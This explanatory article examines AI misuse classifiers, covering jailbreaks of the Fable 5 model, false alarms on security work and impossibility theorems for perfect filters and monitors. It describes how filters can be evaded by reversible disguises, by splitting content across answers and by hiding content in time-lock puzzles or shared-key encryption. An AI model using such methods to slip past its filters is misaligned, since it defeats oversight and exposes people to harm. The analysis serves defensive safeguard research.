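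An exchange classifier can connect the turns of one conversation, but a user can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each step. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 include later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse. This analysis could in principle connect the steps, but only after the model has answered.

### The safety margin on Fable 5

The best-documented cyber classifiers in use are those on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter tends to reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

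On 12 June, soon after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the restriction as broken. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

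These accounts are compatible, because Schneier was concerned with whether anyone got past the filter and Anthropic with what they gained by it. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then requires and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion counts as informational. One that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

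This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. It is less suitable for measuring robustness, since a filter's score can improve just because competing models have become more capable.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security objected that defenders do this routine work every day, so the classifier slowed down the people it was meant to protect.

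### Complaints about false alarms

Security professionals had complained about the filters since the launch, as the IBM researchers' earlier examples show. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai said that terms such as "CVEs", the catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities, often triggered the safeguards during legitimate work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the service had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so by the company's definition these were false alarms.

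Khera's examples seem to come from a word list, but a trained classifier can behave the same way if certain terms were much more common in its harmful training examples than in its harmless ones. It may also react to the general subject, as the models in Campbell and colleagues' study seemed to do. A tester could replace "CVE" with a description such as "published flaw" in a set of harmless requests. If the blocks stop, the word caused them rather than the subject.

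Anthropic's launch figure is hard to compare with these complaints. SecurityBrief Asia reported that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to an older model. Khera called this a false positive rate of roughly 5%, but the figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, about 4.9% of 20-request sessions would contain at least one block. The figure also covers all users, most of whom presumably do no security work, so the rate among defenders could be far higher.

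### Fewer blocks since September

Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks twice since then. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said in September that some users could get roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In November it released Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The two cybersecurity figures shouldn't be combined, because the September one applies to some users and counts interventions per session.

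Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because in the earlier example with 1 harmful request in 10,000, a filter that stopped catching harmful requests altogether would block only about 2% fewer requests in total. To confirm the claim, someone, preferably outside the company, would have to run the same attacks against both versions.

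A filter can flag fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier and later narrowed it by rewriting the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses. The same approach should work for code, where rules could distinguish fixing a known flaw from writing an exploit for it.

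### Fallback models and verified access

When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 does the same for biology. This makes sense if the danger lies in what the stronger model can do that the weaker one can't. Anthropic defines part of the filter's task in this way, as stopping Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while allowing searches for simpler ones.

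That distinction is difficult for an input classifier, because a request to check some code looks the same whether the flaw in it is obvious or subtle. An exchange classifier also sees the model's findings, but it would still have to estimate whether another model could have made them, which is harder than determining whether a program is malicious.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs complained in SecurityWeek that, because of the fallback, users paid twice the Opus rate for Fable 5 and got Opus answers to their security questions.

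Penetration testing and exploit development are part of many security professionals' jobs, but Fable's classifiers block both. Anthropic reasons that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who does it and with whose permission, so it offers the same underlying model with fewer restrictions under the name Mythos. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations to apply for access through its verification programmes. Pogorelec adds that enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This limits what they can do with the model without requiring a judgement on each customer.

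Verification moves some of the risk to applicant checks and account security. It also leaves students, hobbyists and small firms with the filtered version unless they can qualify.

OpenAI uses similar layers. In *Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness*, Mushahwar and Overton describe GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that the company deployed through an initiative called Daybreak. OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 also included a two-stage filter for biology. Its first stage checked only whether a conversation was about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts.

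A subject check is probably less useful for code than for biology. Few ordinary conversations concern biology, so the first stage can clear most of them with little compute. But a large share of ordinary programs use passwords, encryption or network connections, so a first stage that flagged security-related code would have to pass much more of its traffic to the compute-intensive classifier.

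## What no filter can decide

All the filters in the earlier sections made mistakes. Better training and more computing power can reduce the number of mistakes, but no engineering can eliminate them if a filter has to judge every possible program by what it does.

### Rice's theorem

This harmless program searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and prints "hello" if it finds one:

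```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))

n = 4
while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n)):
    n += 2
print("hello")
```

According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but mathematicians have not proved or disproved this since 1742. A filter meant to block exactly the programs that print "hello" could not judge these six lines without a proof or disproof of the conjecture. Trial runs don't help. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, tested a similar program for between 10 and a million steps, and it passed every test.

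Someone may settle Goldbach's conjecture one day, but any other program can take the place of the search:

```python
def greeter():
    puzzle()        # any program that prints nothing
    print("hello")
```

This function prints "hello" if `puzzle` eventually stops, and prints nothing if `puzzle` runs forever. A filter that could always tell whether a program prints "hello" could therefore also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Suppose the function `halts` always gave the right answer:

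```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` predicts that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` runs forever, and if it predicts that `contrary` will run forever, `contrary` stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot exist, and neither can the perfect "hello" filter. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction, because it turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

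In 1953 H. G. Rice proved the general result. If a question is about what programs do rather than how their text looks, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do damage without returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, therefore prove a version for the actions that programs perform. They use the same reduction, replacing `print("hello")` with any forbidden behaviour, or with a permitted one if the rule forbids doing nothing.

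The robustness condition in the first section requires a filter to give the same verdict to any two programs that behave identically, so the verdict can depend only on behaviour. By Rice's theorem, an algorithm can always compute such a verdict only if it is the same for every program. A filter that satisfies the condition for all programs must therefore either block everything or pass everything. A useful filter can still satisfy it for particular edits. For example, a filter that replaces names with placeholders before checking a program gives the same verdict after consistent renaming.

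If a program prints "hello", running it for long enough will confirm this, but no method can confirm that a program never prints it for every program that never does. Pérez-Acle shows that for some rules, no procedure can confirm every violation or clear every program that complies. One such rule is that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two runs that match so far may differ later, and a run that has published less than the other may only be slow.

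### When a perfect filter exists

Amer and colleagues work out which rules a filter can enforce perfectly. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Let $D$ be the set of forbidden outputs, and let $F(x, y) = 1$ mean that the filter blocks answer $y$ to request $x$. The filter is exact if

$$F(x, y) = 1 \iff y \in D$$

for every answer $y$ that the model can give to $x$. The set $D$ is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly says whether a given text belongs to it. The theorem states that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists exactly when $D$ is decidable.

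Half of the proof is immediate, since an algorithm that decides $D$ can serve as the filter. For the other half, take any text $y$. The model can produce it, so a search through all requests and all the model's random choices will eventually find a request $x$ that leads to $y$. Running the exact filter on that pair then shows whether $y$ is forbidden, so the search and the filter together decide $D$.

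If $D$ is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would in principle make it exact, which is impossible. A filter that misses nothing forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a language model as the filter doesn't help, and neither does reading the request, because $F$ already has both parts of the exchange. A filter that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

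The table compares several rules about what to block:

| Forbidden output | Can a filter be exact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains a listed phrase | yes | one pass through the text settles it |
| A program that prints "hello" within 1,000 steps | yes | the filter can run it for 1,000 steps |
| A program that ever prints "hello" | no | Rice's theorem |
| The same, if every program's text gives a limit on its running time | yes | the filter can run each program to its limit |

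An exact filter enforces its rule as written, even if the rule is a poor one, like Copilot's word list. A rule against ransomware matches what people want, but no filter can enforce it exactly on all programs. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such a rule as an acceptable error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker.

They also prove that if there are infinitely many forbidden texts, no algorithm can always determine from a filter's code whether the filter blocks them all. This holds even when a simple list of phrases defines what is forbidden, because infinitely many texts contain a listed phrase. An assessor can still prove that a particular filter blocks every forbidden text, especially if its designers kept it simple.

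### Limits on length and time

Real models produce answers of limited length. If answers can have at most $n$ characters, only finitely many are forbidden, so an exact filter exists, such as a table with the right verdict for each answer. For answers of exactly 1,000 characters, with 100 possible characters, the table would need $100^{1000} = 10^{2000}$ entries. It would also include the Goldbach program, and nobody knows what that entry should be. For an undecidable rule, no algorithm can produce the right filter for every $n$.

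Amer and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that an exact filter for a particular system must be large or slow. But limiting the length of a program doesn't limit how long it runs, as the Goldbach example shows.

A limit on running time makes every rule decidable, since the filter can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a filter that is always right must take nearly all the allowed time on some programs. If a coding agent's programs may run for an hour, a filter that decides much sooner will be wrong about some of them. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some built to contradict the filter, the difficulty came from the programs built to contradict it. That is mildly encouraging, but random programs are a poor model of what programmers write, and attackers don't choose their programs at random.

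Pérez-Acle also proves that for any filter $n$ bits long that never passes a forbidden program, there is a permitted program of about $n$ bits that it fails to clear. For a classifier with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, that program would be about 8 gigabytes, far too long for a chat answer. Shorter examples may exist, but the errors researchers have measured on everyday packages and scripts probably have more ordinary causes, which training and better design can address.

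### The argument from reversible disguises

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, offer an argument that also applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that disguising a forbidden text doesn't make it acceptable if the recipient can undo the disguise. Suppose a rule forbids the answer "cat" and permits "dog", but a user and a model have agreed to swap the two words. When the model writes "dog", the user reads "cat", so under this assumption "dog" should be forbidden too.

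For any forbidden text and any permitted text, some reversible change turns the first into the second. A filter that checks only the answer cannot determine which changes the user can undo, so every answer might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such a filter must permit either every answer or none.

This doesn't contradict the table of verdicts, because Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of texts, while here the set depends on what the recipient can decode.

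The argument needs three premises, and they fit real services unevenly:

- The model must apply the disguise accurately. In 2023 models often made mistakes on such tasks, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged, but they expected tools that run code to help. Current coding agents have such tools, so this premise has become more realistic.
- The user must know how to undo the disguise without already knowing the answer. Someone who chose the swap in the example already had "cat" in mind and learned nothing. A useful disguise has to work on answers the user has never seen, as encryption does.
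- The filter must read only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that this result doesn't cover filters that read requests and answers together, and they did not consider filters that read the model's activations. Exchange classifiers and probes are therefore outside it.

Forbidding any text that might have a forbidden meaning is also very strict. In a conversation about pets, "dog" almost certainly means dog. A filter that estimates probabilities can take this context into account, but it will sometimes make errors.

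Glukhov and colleagues also consider the extreme case of splitting harmful content, which the previous section described. Even if a filter permits only two different answers, each answer can carry one bit of information. A 1,000-byte program would then take 8,000 answers, which a service could easily notice or limit. Glukhov and colleagues add that the user has to know how to put the pieces together, which is sometimes the knowledge they lack.

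### The argument from cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where a good filter exists in principle but would take too long to run. Its main result uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

A small example shows where the difference comes from. Start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can use a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and because (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, only the remainder of 1,024 after division by 24 matters:

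$$2^{2^{10}} \equiv 2^{1024 \bmod 24} = 2^{16} \equiv 16 \pmod{35}.$$

This takes four squarings instead of ten. For a million squarings, the shortcut would still need only a handful of multiplications, while anyone without it would have to do the squarings one after another. Anyone can factor 35, but real puzzles use the product of two primes so large that nobody knows how to recover them in a reasonable time.

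Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, a model and a source of harmful requests exist that defeat every filter much faster than the model. The harmful content is inside a puzzle, in a request that looks like all the others. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The result depends on these premises:

| Premise | Fit with a real code model |
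|---|---|
| Nobody can solve the puzzles quickly | widely believed but unproven |
| Harmless requests are numerous and varied | good for any popular service |
| The filter is much faster than the model | good for a small classifier, weaker for a large one |
| The filter reads only the request | poor for exchange classifiers |
| The filter has no access to the model's internals | poor for probes |
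| The model recognises and opens the puzzles | requires a specially built model |

The last premise is the hardest to accept. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived. An ordinary model would need instructions for opening the puzzle, and a filter could read those instructions. The premise is more plausible for a model from an untrusted developer, who could have built in the behaviour. Ball and colleagues also argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, and cite a flaw that let thieves take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This example is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built such a model.

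If the model shares a secret key with malicious users, the result holds even against filters with much more computing time. A public-key version needs no shared secret, because anyone can encrypt a message that only the model can decrypt.

A separate theorem covers filters that read both the request and the answer, and may run longer than the model did. Its proof constructs a model whose harmful answers look the same as harmless ones to any efficient filter. But the proof also defines harm so that judging an answer requires solving a puzzle contained in it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filters must fail on a standard chosen in advance, such as whether a program encrypts other people's files. Anyone who wants to use the hidden content also has to extract it, which takes more computation than the filter is allowed.

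Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot guarantee safety, and that a model needs judgement of its own. Their proofs support this for the worst case, but give little indication of how often a filter would fail on a model that its developer trained in good faith.

### Error rates and refusals

None of these theorems sets a minimum average error rate. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of texts accounts for all but a small share $\delta$ of the model's answers. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that collection and block everything else. It would never miss a forbidden answer and would wrongly block at most a share $\delta$ of all answers. If a million texts covered 99.9% of answers, the filter would wrongly block at most 1 in 1,000. Building the filter requires labelling the texts correctly, which no single algorithm can do for every collection if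 the rule is undecidable. Code models also rarely write the same long program twice, so the collection would have to be enormous.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is looking for the errors. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses by attackers, $\sigma$ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss from such an answer. If no loss is negative, Amer and colleagues show that

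$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha \sigma \lambda.$$

Suppose attackers account for 1 use in 10,000. If 5% of their attempts succeed, a harmful answer gets through at least once in 200,000 uses on average. If they find a method that always works, a harmful answer gets through at least once in 10,000 uses, although the filter's average error rate has barely changed.

A filter can avoid missing harmful programs by rejecting every program it can't analyse, so it doesn't have to reach the right verdict on all of them. Pérez-Acle suggests dividing programs into those the filter must pass, those it must block and those where either verdict is acceptable. The filter then needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must pass and none that it must block. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the model can only choose from a small set of approved answers.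 People can check each answer beforehand, and a disguised message is very unlikely to match one by chance, but such a model could hardly write new code.

A less drastic option is to accept only programs with a known limit on their running time. For example, a company could allow loops that repeat a fixed number of times and reject open-ended `while` loops. A filter could then run each program to completion, if the limit is short enough. The restriction has to affect what programs can compute, because rules about indentation or naming leave the original problem unchanged.

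Refusing more can also reduce safety. Amer and colleagues note that a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy, such as an unfamiliar way to find a vulnerability. Disguises have a drawback too, since they made a model less accurate in the tests described in the previous section. The theorems don't account for this loss of accuracy because they assume that the model applies the disguise perfectly.

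### What a monitor can enforce

A filter has to predict what a program will do, while a monitor checks each action just before it happens. No filter now available can determine whether the Goldbach program will print "hello". A monitor that checks every `print` call can prevent that output by stopping the program if it ever reaches that line. This doesn't require knowing whether the conjecture is true.

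Amer and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of actions. When a program has performed the sequence $s$ and is about to perform action $a$, the monitor must decide whether $sa$ is forbidden. An exact monitor stops every forbidden sequence before its last action and never interrupts a permitted one. Such a monitor exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are forbidden.

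This is easy for a list of forbidden actions, since the monitor only has to look up the next action. The rule can also depend on earlier actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily limit on payments to one person. With a limit of 100, the monitor allows payments of 40 and 30 but blocks a further payment of 50, because the total would reach 120.

This guarantee requires the monitor to observe every relevant action, including those of any other programs that the first one starts. Programs can also reveal information indirectly, for instance through how long they take to run, which a list of file and network operations won't show. The monitor must also be able to stop each action before it takes effect, since recording a payment, for example, doesn't reverse it.

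The rule must also refer to actions, so that the sequence so far settles whether the next step is allowed. Ray's example of a rule that fails this test is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the program requests a payment, the monitor can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. Allowing the payment may break the rule, while blocking it may stop a program that would have complied. The rule that a program's output must not depend on a secret has a similar problem, since it compares two runs and the monitor observes only one. A company can instead forbid all network connections after a program reads the secret file. A monitor can enforce that exactly, but it will also stop programs that would have sent only data unrelated to the secret.

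Monitors lose their advantage over filters when the forbidden action is delivering a text. Amer and colleagues prove that if no filter can decide exactly which texts are forbidden, no monitor can decide exactly which ones to deliver. A chat model only delivers text, so a monitor on its output faces the same problem as a filter. A coding agent may also write a harmful program to a file, and writing files is an ordinary action. A monitor can stop the program's harmful actions if the program later runs under it, but not if someone copies the program to another machine and runs it there unmonitored.

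A rule stated in terms of actions can also leave out what makes an action harmful. For example, a monitor that blocks encryption will stop backup tools as well as ransomware. Telling them apart requires information about whether the owner agreed to the encryption. Some of this information can come from outside the program, such as from a list of folders the owner has approved. Otherwise the monitor has to rely on a classifier.

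One of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The monitor can check the list exactly, but only a fallible classifier can judge whether a message contains personal data. For each rate of misses, the available information sets a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of rules can beat. More information can improve this trade-off, but doesn't always. An agent may try something else after a block, so error rates from recorded runs may not match those of the live system. Ray recommends testing with the monitor switched on, so that the results include what the agent does after each block.
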